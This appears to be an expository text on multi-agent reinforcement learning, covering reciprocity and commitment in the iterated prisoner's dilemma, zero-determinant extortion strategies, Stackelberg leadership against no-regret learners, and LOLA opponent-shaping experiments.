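# Reciprocity and Commitment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

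## Repeated games, best responses and learned commitments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that earned more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in one environment. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others are usually learning too.

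Game theorists have studied situations like this since the 1950s, and multi-agent reinforcement learning takes most of its vocabulary from them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history the agent can observe. Reciprocity means making one's cooperation depend on the other player's past cooperation. Commitment means keeping to a policy even when departing from it would bring more reward, so that others adapt to it. A player who punishes a defector at the expense of its own reward shows both, which is perhaps why people confuse them. But an agent can reciprocate without committing, and the difference matters a good deal for judging what a trained agent has learned.

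### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher score whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who each take the better action get 1 each when they could have had 3. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025).

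Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds, so they can sustain cooperation if neither knows which round is the last. If both knew, they would defect in the last round regardless of what happened before it. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

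The usual way to avoid this is to use a discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, next round's payoff counts for 0.9 of its face value, the payoff after that for 0.81, and so on. We can also read the discount factor as the probability that another round will happen. Getting 3 in every round is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and getting 1 in every round is worth 10.

A policy for a repeated game can depend on the full history of play, but most of the research uses memory-one policies, which depend only on both players' actions in the previous round. Five probabilities specify a memory-one policy: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible previous rounds, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own action written first. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, so its probabilities are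 1 for the first round and then 1, 0, 1, 0. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects and then always defects, which gives 1 and then 1, 0, 0, 0. Pavlov cooperates first, then repeats its last action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, which gives 1 and then 1, 0, 0, 1.

Tit-for-tat became famous through computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. It won twice, the second time against entrants who all knew the first result. Its reputation has since declined, and in a close replication two decades later it came fourteenth of fifty. Its success depends on who else is playing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

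Rational players in a repeated game can sustain almost any amount of cooperation. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the classical result that, if the players care enough about the future, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure against a hostile opponent is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. In the proof, both players follow an agreed pattern, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player down to its secure minimum forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, so permanent cooperation qualifies. So does a lopsided arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only every second round, for averages of 1.5 and 4. The theorem does not predict which of these many equilibria a pair of learners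 will find.

### Why two naive learners usually defect

A policy-gradient learner doesn't solve for equilibria. It stores its policy as a set of adjustable numbers, θ, plays a batch of games, and then makes each action it took more or less likely according to how well things went afterwards:

θ ← θ + α · E[ Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ − B(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability of the action taken in round t after history sₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move θ to raise that probability. Rₜ is the discounted return from that round on. B(sₜ) is a baseline, roughly the expected return after sₜ, so an action becomes more likely only if its return exceeds the baseline. γ is the discount factor, α is the step size, and E is the average over the games in the batch.

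A naive learner is an agent that improves its own return in this way while treating the opponent's policy as fixed. This assumption is false when the opponent is also learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a non-stationary environment, because the opponent is part of the agent's environment and keeps changing, partly in response to the agent.

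*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses a simplified dilemma in which cooperating costs the cooperator c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c. Each policy depends only on the opponent's last action, cooperating with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. The difference r = p − q is the degree of reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, while always cooperating and always defecting both have r = 0 because neither responds to the opponent's actions.

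Suppose an agent cooperates a little more often. Each extra act costs it c. Its opponent responds by cooperating r times as much more, which returns b times r. So extra cooperation pays exactly when the opponent's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, and otherwise the agent gains by cooperating less, after every history. (The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't reduce to a single cost and benefit, so the exact ratio doesn't carry over to them. The logic does.)

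Most opponents fall below that threshold at the start of training. If c is half of b, and p and q are drawn uniformly at random, only one policy in eight has r above one half. Wolfe and Plotkin calculate that against such a random population the gradient points towards less cooperation from every starting policy. Both learners therefore start to defect more, whatever the other did. This reduces each learner's reciprocity, which removes any reason the other still had to cooperate. Becoming more reciprocal would change what the opponent learns next, but a naive learner's gradient has no term for that effect. Opponent shaping, which means choosing one's behaviour or updates for their effect on what the opponent learns, is an attempt to account for it.

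In experiments, too, learners that pursue only their own payoff mostly end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of naive learners with memory-one policies on a version of the game where mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection −2. The pairs averaged −1.98 over 50 runs. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, replaced the gradient with a cruder procedure, in which a learner tries a small random change to its policy and keeps it if its own payoff rises. With a benefit twice the cost, about 6% of 100,000 random starting pairs reached mutual cooperation. The overwhelming majority settled on defection, and pairs that started out defecting never stopped.

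Q-learning, an older method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation, can do better in self-play, where an agent trains against a copy of itself. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that such learners can converge on Pavlov and reports similar behaviour in experiments with neural-network versions.

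Large populations can escape mutual defection as well. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave 2,500 naive gradient learners the same learning rate, all of them ended up defecting. When they spread the rates out around the same average, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives some defections. Forgiveness collapses early in both cases. But once nearly everyone defects, a learner hardly ever meets cooperation, so its response to cooperation barely affects its payoff and the gradient barely changes that response. Slow learners who began with high reciprocity reach this stage with most of it intact, and there are enough of them to make cooperation worthwhile again. Random noise in the updates also restored cooperation in the population with uniform rates, but an isolated pair, the standard set-up in this field, still ended in mutual defection with noise.

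### One defection, two numbers

Suppose two tit-for-tat players face the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. If both always cooperate, each gets a discounted total of 30. If one player instead defects once and then returns to tit-for-tat, it gets 5 in that round. In the next round it copies its opponent's cooperation while the opponent copies its defection, so it gets 0. The two keep alternating this way forever, and the first defector's payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0, … are worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3.

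Defecting once therefore loses about 3.7, and other departures also lose. Permanent defection earns 14. The best of these departures, defecting once and then cooperating even when the opponent retaliates, earns 29.3. So tit-for-tat is a policy-level best response to itself, meaning that no whole policy, judged from the start, earns more against it. Unconditional cooperation is also a best response, since it too earns 30 against tit-for-tat.

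Cooperating is the act-level best response to tit-for-tat, meaning the action that maximises the agent's expected return from this point on, given how the opponent will in fact respond. The agent accepts 3 this round instead of 5, but this is not a sacrifice because defecting would lower its expected return. A far-sighted agent would therefore cooperate even if it had no capacity for commitment.

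Suppose the opponent has just defected by accident, and both players otherwise follow tit-for-tat. The opponent will cooperate next, because the victim cooperated last round. If the victim cooperates anyway, mutual cooperation resumes and the victim's return from here is 30. If it retaliates, as tit-for-tat requires, its payoffs alternate between 5 and 0, starting with 5, for a return of 26.3. These returns are the same as before because the victim faces the same choice as the first defector. An agent that retaliates here departs from its act-level best response and lowers its return by 3.7.

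This also holds at other discount factors. With these payoffs, alternation is worth less than steady cooperation when the discount factor is above two thirds, so a player gains from neither the first defection nor the retaliation. Below two thirds, a player gains from both, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter the first defection.

Tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium when played against itself, but it is generally not subgame perfect. Subgame perfection requires the policies to be best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories they would never produce. Fudenberg and Maskin note the same weakness in the simple proof of the folk theorem, since the other players may have no interest in carrying out the punishment after a deviation. They also show that, with two sufficiently patient players, other punishments can support the same range of outcomes without this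 weakness.

Grim trigger is thoroughly reciprocal, but against its own copy its punishment needs no commitment in the sense used here. After one defection, both players defect for ever, and each gets a total of 10 from that point. A player who cooperated for one round would get 0 and then return to mutual defection, for a total of 9. Carrying out the threat is therefore the best act available, given what the other player will do. Tit-for-tat does involve commitment when it plays its own copy. Philosophers dispute whether an agent that carries out a costly retaliation still maximises expected utility.

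Ordinary training can leave such a retaliation in place because the policy gradient averages only over rounds that the agents actually play. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes never reach the history in which retaliating would lower their own payoff, so the gradient does not train how they would act there.

### Telling a conditional policy from a cooperative one

A high rate of cooperation is poor evidence of reciprocity. Two unconditional cooperators cooperate in every round, but so do pairs of tit-for-tat, grim or Pavlov players. To tell these policies apart, an experimenter has to see how they respond after a player defects.

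The simplest way to examine a memory-one policy is to read its five cooperation probabilities. Foerster and colleagues plotted these at the end of training, and the naive learners' probabilities clustered near zero for every history, so those agents were defecting regardless of what had happened rather than punishing defection. A neural network that takes in a long history cannot be summarized in five numbers, but one can feed it chosen histories and record how likely it is to cooperate after each. These probabilities are less informative for histories the agent rarely or never met in training, where they may reflect little more than the network's initialization.

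Another method is to force one player to defect once, then let both policies continue. The table shows the result for four policies, each playing against a copy of itself. The last column gives the defector's return from the forced round onward, with a discount factor of 0.9. Uninterrupted cooperation would have returned 30.

| Policy | Opening; then after CC, CD, DC, DD | What follows the forced defection | Defector's return |
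|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1; 1, 1, 1, 1 | Cooperation resumes at once | 32 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1; 1, 0, 1, 0 | The players take turns defecting | 26.3 |
| Grim trigger | 1; 1, 0, 0, 0 | Both defect for ever | 14 |
| Pavlov | 1; 1, 0, 0, 1 | Both defect once, then cooperate | 30.2 |

Pavlov punishes defection, but slightly too mildly for these payoffs, so a defection earns 0.2 more than cooperating. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* treats Pavlov as a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is correct only when the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection is large enough relative to the temptation to defect.

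A forced defection shows whether an agent reciprocates, but does not by itself show commitment. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat both retaliate, but only tit-for-tat loses by doing so. Establishing commitment also requires calculating what the agent would have earned against that particular opponent by not retaliating.

Both policies change during training, so it can be hard to tell which agent is responsible for the outcome. An experimenter can avoid this problem by freezing one policy and training a new naive learner against it. The learner's behaviour then shows what the frozen policy rewards. Meulemans and colleagues trained pairs of agents to anticipate twenty of the opponent's learning steps, and these agents earned little against each other. When the researchers froze one of the policies and trained a randomly initialised naive learner against it, the learner came to cooperate, although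 the frozen policy took the larger share of the gains. The policy was extortionate, meaning that it made this unequal cooperation the opponent's best reply. The original pairs scored poorly because both agents were extortionate, not because both had learned to defect unconditionally.

Finally, one can change the opponent. A frozen policy that cooperates equally with a constant cooperator and a constant defector isn't reciprocating, even if it cooperates often. If the agent is still learning, changing the opponent also tests its learning rule. McAvoy and colleagues applied this test to data from an experiment in which people unknowingly played against one of two computer programs. One program was generous and the other extortionate, but steady cooperation earned participants the most money against both. Cooperation started at about 31% in both groups. By the last three rounds it had reached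 85% against the generous program and only 33% against the extortionate one, so payoff maximisation alone cannot account for how these people adapted. The difference disappeared when participants knew beforehand that they faced a computer.

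## What theory says about committing against an opponent who learns

The best response to an opponent's current behaviour can be a poor choice if the opponent adapts. A fixed policy that does worse at first may earn more once the opponent has adjusted to it.

### The leader's payoff

The simplest model of committing against an opponent who learns is the Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and then does whatever is best for itself. The leader's Stackelberg payoff is the most it can get by committing.

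Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, gives an example of two firms deciding how much to produce. Rowena can choose normal or high output, and Colin low or normal. Rowena's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Colin: low | Colin: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena: normal | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena: high | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Normal output gives Rowena a higher payoff whatever Colin does: 16 instead of 15 if he chooses low output, and 13 instead of 9 if he chooses normal output. Colin's best reply to normal output is normal output, so the only Nash equilibrium gives them 13 each. But if Rowena commits to high output, Colin's best reply is low output, which gives him 7 instead of 6, and Rowena gets 15.

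She can do slightly better by committing to a mixture. If she chooses high output with probability h, Colin expects 12 − 5h from low output and 13 − 7h from normal output, so he prefers low output when h is above one half. Rowena then earns 16 − h, so she wants the smallest h at which he still chooses low output. When h is exactly one half, he is indifferent. If he breaks the tie by choosing low output, she earns her Stackelberg payoff of 15.5 and he earns 9.5.

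While Colin is producing little, Rowena could always gain an extra 1 by choosing normal output for a round. If he reacts to her average behaviour, a far-sighted Rowena has a reason not to do this too often even without commitment, because he would go back to normal output. In a known last round, or if Colin has stopped adjusting, only commitment would keep her at high output.

Committing first doesn't help the leader in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the follower's best reply is to defect whichever action the leader commits to. The leader's Stackelberg payoff is therefore 1, the same as for mutual defection. To benefit from commitment, the leader has to commit to a conditional policy for the repeated game, such as tit-for-tat. A patient opponent does best against tit-for-tat by cooperating, which gives each player 3. Game theorists long assumed that no simple policy could force an opponent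 to accept less than an equal share.

### Extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such policies exist. They called them zero-determinant strategies because they found them by setting a certain determinant to zero. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave a shorter argument, which he credited to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund.

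Take a player X with a memory-one policy, and write p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ for its probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with X's own action first. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these outcomes over a very long game. X's overall rate of cooperation is v₁ + v₂. We can also compute it from the policy, as p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, because every round after the first follows one of the four outcomes. Both expressions describe the same long sequence of rounds, shifted by one, so they must be equal:

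(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0

This holds whatever the opponent Y does and however much Y remembers. The four coefficients are entirely under X's control. Suppose X makes each of them proportional to

(X's payoff − 1) − χ(Y's payoff − 1)

in the corresponding outcome, where 1 is the payoff of mutual defection. The weighted sum of these quantities is then zero, and if s_X and s_Y are the players' average payoffs, it follows that

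s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1).

X's gain over mutual defection is always χ times Y's. Press and Dyson call χ the extortion factor. The table gives an example with χ = 3 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Last round (X, Y) | X's gain over 1 | Y's gain over 1 | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | X's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
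| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The divisor 26 is arbitrary. Any number from 13 upwards gives valid probabilities, and a larger one only makes X slower to change its action.

If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. X leaves CC with probability 4/26 and DC with probability 7/26, so over time the players both cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds and X exploits Y in the other 4/11. X averages 41/11 (about 3.73) and Y averages 21/11 (about 1.91). Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, which is the expected ratio of three to one.

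Y has no better reply than to cooperate every time. Every possible pair of average payoffs is a weighted average of the four outcomes (3, 3), (0, 5), (5, 0) and (1, 1), and X's policy confines the pair to a line that starts at (1, 1). Both players' payoffs rise along this line until it meets the edge joining (3, 3) to (5, 0), where X averages 3.73 and Y averages 1.91. No pair of payoffs beyond that edge is possible. Y cooperates in both of the outcomes that the edge joins, so any defection that makes up a lasting share of play lowers Y's own average. If Y always defects, both players average 1.

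X could demand a larger factor. As the factor grows, X's best payoff approaches 13/3, but Y's approaches 1 and Y's incentive to cooperate disappears. With a factor of 1 and the smallest allowed divisor, the same method produces tit-for-tat.

The extortioner, X, is not playing a best response to the cooperation it obtains. If Y had settled on unconditional cooperation and would never change, X could earn 5 a round by always defecting, about 1.27 more than it earns by extortion. X benefits from its policy because the policy led Y to cooperate.

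### Whether the opponent gives in

The opponent's best reply is of little use to the extortioner if the opponent never finds it. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that made small changes to its policy, each of which raised its own payoff, while the extortioner kept its extortion factor at 5. Every run ended at the extortioner's maximum payoff, 3.94 against the opponent's 1.59, though they had no proof that this would always happen. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) reports that Chen and Zinger later proved it without discounting, for a subset of prisoner's dilemmas that includes the usual payoffs, and extends the proof to discounted games. If the opponent keeps making changes that raise its payoff until none is left, it ends up cooperating in the first round and continuing to cooperate even after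 the extortioner exploits it. The discount factor has to be high enough for the extortioner's policy to exist, which for the payoffs here means above one half.

These proofs assume an opponent that looks only at its own payoff and treats X as fixed. Press and Dyson point out that if the opponent thinks X might relent, the game becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it at a cost to both. The opponent may then get a better offer by refusing to cooperate. But if X has fixed its policy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, refusing only hurts the opponent further.

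Evidence from human players fits this distinction fairly well. In the experiment described earlier, people who did not know they faced a program mostly resisted extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games in which participants knew their opponents were computers and played long enough to learn how to respond. They came to cooperate about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

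Extortion also works only if the other player doesn't attempt it. If both players enforce a factor of 3, each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, connect this to the instability of extortion in large evolving populations. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues trained had the same problem when they played each other.

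### Games whose state changes

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are the same every round. In a stochastic game, they depend on a state, such as the position of a resource, that changes over time, partly in response to what the players do. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends zero-determinant strategies to this setting.

X first chooses a linear relation for the long-run payoffs, for example that they should be equal. Let Φ(s, x, y) be the amount by which a single round in state s, with actions x and y, departs from that relation. X's policy enforces the relation against every opponent if there is some function ψ of the state and X's own action such that, for every state and pair of actions,

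Φ(s, x, y) = ψ(s, x) − δ E[ψ(s′, x′)] − (1 − δ) E[ψ(s₀, x₀)].

Here δ is the discount factor, s′ and x′ are the next state and X's next action, and s₀ and x₀ are the initial state and action. One can think of ψ as a running account. An imbalance in one round changes how X acts in the next, and the expected change in the account cancels the imbalance. In a game with several states, X may need many rounds to correct an imbalance.

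McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues also turned the equation into a training objective. Their "enforcer" represents its policy and ψ with neural networks, which are trained to shrink the difference between the two sides of the equation. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with equal payoffs as the target, it learned something close to tit-for-tat after training against 100 random opponents. The method also worked in a two-state version. In another game, players could choose a moderate form of cooperation or one that requires a larger sacrifice. No policy could enforce the chosen target exactly in that game, but the enforcer still learned a policy that made the moderate form, which is the efficient one, a selfish opponent's best choice.

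The opponents did not always learn to cooperate. In one test, a policy-gradient learner played a prisoner's dilemma whose rounds were separated by rounds with no reward. Average payoffs rose over 100 runs, but in some runs the learner struggled, even though the enforcer had already made cooperation the learner's most profitable choice. *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) examines the equal-payoff case when individual rounds are lopsided and the game is symmetric only on average.

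### Leading a no-regret learner

Zero-determinant strategies exploit the structure of one family of games. A second group of theorems covers games in general but makes assumptions about the learner. The usual assumption concerns regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by always playing its best single action against the same sequence of opposing actions. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

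Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a leader can secure an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg payoff against any such learner. They assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action or mixture does at least as well in every case. The example of the two firms illustrates the proof. Rowena chooses high output with probability 0.51 in every round. Low output then gives Colin 0.02 more per round than normal output, so each time he chooses normal output he adds 0.02 to his expected regret. For his average regret to vanish, the share of rounds in which he does this must also vanish. Rowena's average payoff therefore approaches 15.49, and she does not need to know which algorithm he uses.

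Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dominated action, so the theorem doesn't apply there. No leader can teach this kind of learner to cooperate from round to round. The learner's success is measured by regret, which is calculated with the other player's actions held fixed, the same assumption the naive learner makes. Each cooperation therefore adds at least 1 to its regret, even when defecting would provoke retaliation. A learner with no regret in this sense will end up defecting against tit-for-tat. To respond to reciprocity, it would have to choose among policies for the repeated game and judge each by its consequences.

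Deng and colleagues proved that a leader cannot get more than its Stackelberg payoff per round, except by an amount that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, if the two players' payoffs always have the same sum or if the learner has only two actions. The same limit applies if the learner has no swap regret. This standard is stricter because it also counts what the learner would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it.

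Many popular algorithms don't meet that standard. Multiplicative weights, for example, is mean-based, meaning it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far would have been well below another's. Deng and colleagues built a game to exploit this. The leader's payoff is listed first, and ε is a very small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
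| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg payoff here is 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner replies with Mid and the leader gets −2. If it plays Bottom less often, no column gives it more than 0. The leader can do better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The learner starts by favouring Left. By the halfway point, Mid's cumulative payoff is far below zero and Right's is zero. After the switch, Left's total soon falls below zero. Mid is now the best reply, but its total takes the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays Right for nearly all of that half, which gives the leader 2 a round and an average of about 1 over the whole game.

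The learner ends with almost no ordinary regret, since none of its three actions would have done noticeably better if played in every round. But it has a great deal of swap regret, because Mid would have given it a payoff of 1 in each round where it played Right.

Several later papers study which learners resist this treatment. To resist it, a learner with private information must keep a more demanding form of swap regret low, and *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) derives the leader's benchmark for that case. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that a leader facing two learners can fall short of its Stackelberg payoff, which the paper defines by assuming the followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. The leader can still guarantee a weaker, correlated version of that payoff.

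A leader can still get its Stackelberg payoff against a learner with no swap regret, but no more than that. Colin has only two actions, so if he has no regret he has no swap regret either, and he still ends up with about 9.5 instead of 13. Learners with no swap regret may even be easier to lead. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) review a result by Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli that, in some games, a leader that does not know the learner's payoffs can find its Stackelberg strategy in a reasonable number of rounds if the learner has no swap regret, but needs exponentially many against a mean-based learner. A mean-based learner's long memory makes it slow to react to the leader's experiments.

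### Why a rule that learns equilibrium does not learn itself

If an opponent can lead a learner in this way, why would anyone adopt that learning rule? Schipper treats the choice of rule as a game. Each player picks a rule and uses it to play every game in some large class, and the player's payoff is its long-run average payoff across those games.

Schipper considers learning rules with two properties that researchers have often wanted. First, the rule should be uncoupled, meaning it may use the player's own payoffs and both players' past actions, but not the opponent's payoffs. Second, when both players use such rules, play should settle on a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game whenever that game has one in which neither player randomises. Such rules exist, but Schipper proved that none of them is an equilibrium choice in the game where players choose their rules.

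His counterexample uses the two firms and a second game that differs only in Rowena's payoffs. In the second game, high output pays her 17 or 14, depending on what Colin does, and is better than normal output either way. The equilibrium of that game is high output for her and low output for him. Colin's payoffs are the same in both games, and his learning rule does not depend on hers. So if Rowena plays the first game exactly as she would play the second, Colin must settle on low output there too. She then earns 15, instead of the 13 she would have earned by learning honestly.

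Schipper calls this strategic teaching. The rule cannot "learn itself", in the sense that players who used it to choose a learning rule could not settle on both using it, because each would gain by becoming a teacher. Averaged over all two-player games that have an equilibrium without randomisation, a teacher gets at least the Stackelberg payoff for commitments to a single action, and strictly more than it would get by learning.

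The teacher in this proof knows the learner's payoffs, but Schipper shows that it doesn't need to if the learner's rule depends only on a limited number of recent rounds and the teacher has a longer memory. The teacher first learns how the learner responds, and then starts teaching. The impossibility result has narrow exceptions. In games that players can solve by discarding their own dominated actions, such as the single prisoner's dilemma, there is nothing to teach. A suitable learning rule is also safe within the class of games where one outcome is best for both players.

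An opponent cannot teach a player who ignores the opponent's actions. Schipper's example is the Lemke-Howson algorithm, which computes an equilibrium from both players' payoffs alone. If both players use it, neither gains by switching to another rule.

In their 2004 work on efficient learning equilibrium, Brafman and Tennenholtz instead required the learning rules themselves to be in equilibrium. In every game of the class considered, a player must gain almost nothing by abandoning its rule, and the rules must reach good payoffs within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. They showed that such rules exist for two players who can observe each other's actions and payoffs. The players explore the game and compute what to play, and if one departs from the plan, the other punishes it by holding its payoff down.

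This doesn't contradict Schipper's theorem, because the rules use the opponent's payoffs and so are not uncoupled. Schipper also averages over games, while Brafman and Tennenholtz require stability in each game separately. Their solution depends on punishment, and as in the simple proof of the folk theorem, the punisher may have to give up its act-level best response to punish.

### From profitable commitments to trained ones

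In most of these theorems, the leader is given its policy. Press and Dyson derived theirs with algebra, Rowena knows Colin's payoffs, and the enforcer minimises a formula that its designers wrote for the purpose. None of this implies that an agent trained on its own reward would learn the same policy.

The best commitment can be very hard to compute, even with full information. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis studied a leader that knows both players' payoffs and the exact rule of a mean-based learner. They proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a sequence of actions that comes within a certain fixed loss per round of the best one. This is a worst-case result that relies on carefully tuned games whose size grows with the number of rounds, and the question is open for games with slightly random payoffs. The result also matters less for a leader content with the plain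 Stackelberg strategy, which is easy to compute when the payoffs are known. In zero-sum games, efficient methods come close to the best sequence.

The greater obstacle for reinforcement learning is probably that the leader's own updates move her away from the commitment. Suppose Rowena is a naive learner who adjusts her probability of high output by following her gradient. High output earns her 1 less than normal output if Colin is producing little, and 4 less if he is producing the normal amount, so her gradient points towards normal output in both cases. She will give up high output long before Colin has learned to produce little, and the two will settle at payoffs of 13 each. Her training would favour the commitment only if it measured her payoff after Colin had responded to her change, or at least estimated how he was about to respond.

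## Experiments with agents that anticipate the opponent's next learning step

Foerster and colleagues built Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a learning rule in which each agent estimates its opponent's next learning step. Most of the methods that followed modify LOLA to fix its flaws.

### The LOLA update

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be the two agents' expected discounted returns, each of which depends on both agents' policy parameters. In this notation, a naive learner's update is

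θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁ and α is the step size. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is about to change its own parameters by

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂,

where η is the opponent's assumed step size. The LOLA agent tries to maximise its return after that change, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). If the change is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

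The next step is to differentiate this with respect to θ₁. The important point is that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ too, because what the opponent learns depends on how the agent behaves. The factor ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁, but Foerster and colleagues ignored that dependence in order to concentrate on the opponent's learning. Their update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The last term is new. ∇₂V₁ gives the changes in the opponent's policy that would benefit the agent. ∇₁∇₂V₂ is a matrix of second derivatives that gives the effect of the agent's policy on the opponent's next learning step. Their product moves the agent towards policies that teach the opponent to behave in ways that benefit the agent.

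In the prisoner's dilemma, this favours conditional cooperation. A naive opponent learns to cooperate more only if the agent's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b, the ratio of cooperation's cost to its benefit. The agent earns more when the opponent cooperates, so the new term increases the agent's reciprocity. Cooperating equally more after every history would leave its reciprocity unchanged and would not strengthen the opponent's incentive to cooperate.

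The ordinary gradient still pushes the agent towards defection, so the result depends on the assumed step size, η. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) compared several opponent-shaping methods on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and all of them ended in mutual defection when η was low.

In larger games, an agent can't calculate these derivatives exactly and has to estimate them from sampled play. To estimate the second derivatives, it credits each of the opponent's rewards jointly to the actions both agents had taken up to that point. The agent therefore needs to know the opponent's rewards as well as the opponent's policy.

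### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA on memory-one policies, for which they could compute the gradients exactly. As before, each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A lone defector received 0 and its opponent −3, and the discount factor was 0.96. They compared 50 pairs of LOLA agents with the 50 naive pairs described earlier, then repeated the experiment with gradients estimated from sampled games.

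| Learners | Play fitting tit-for-tat | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, sampled gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, sampled gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The 20.8% for naive learners can't be the share of pairs that sustained cooperation through tit-for-tat, because the average reward would then have been about −1.8. The learned probabilities are clearer evidence of tit-for-tat. LOLA agents usually cooperated in the first round and after the opponent had cooperated, and usually defected after it had defected.

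Exact tit-for-tat is a commitment with these payoffs too, because retaliating after an accidental defection gives a discounted average payoff of about −1.47 a round, while forgiving gives −1. The trained policies only approximate tit-for-tat, so the loss from retaliating would differ for any particular pair.

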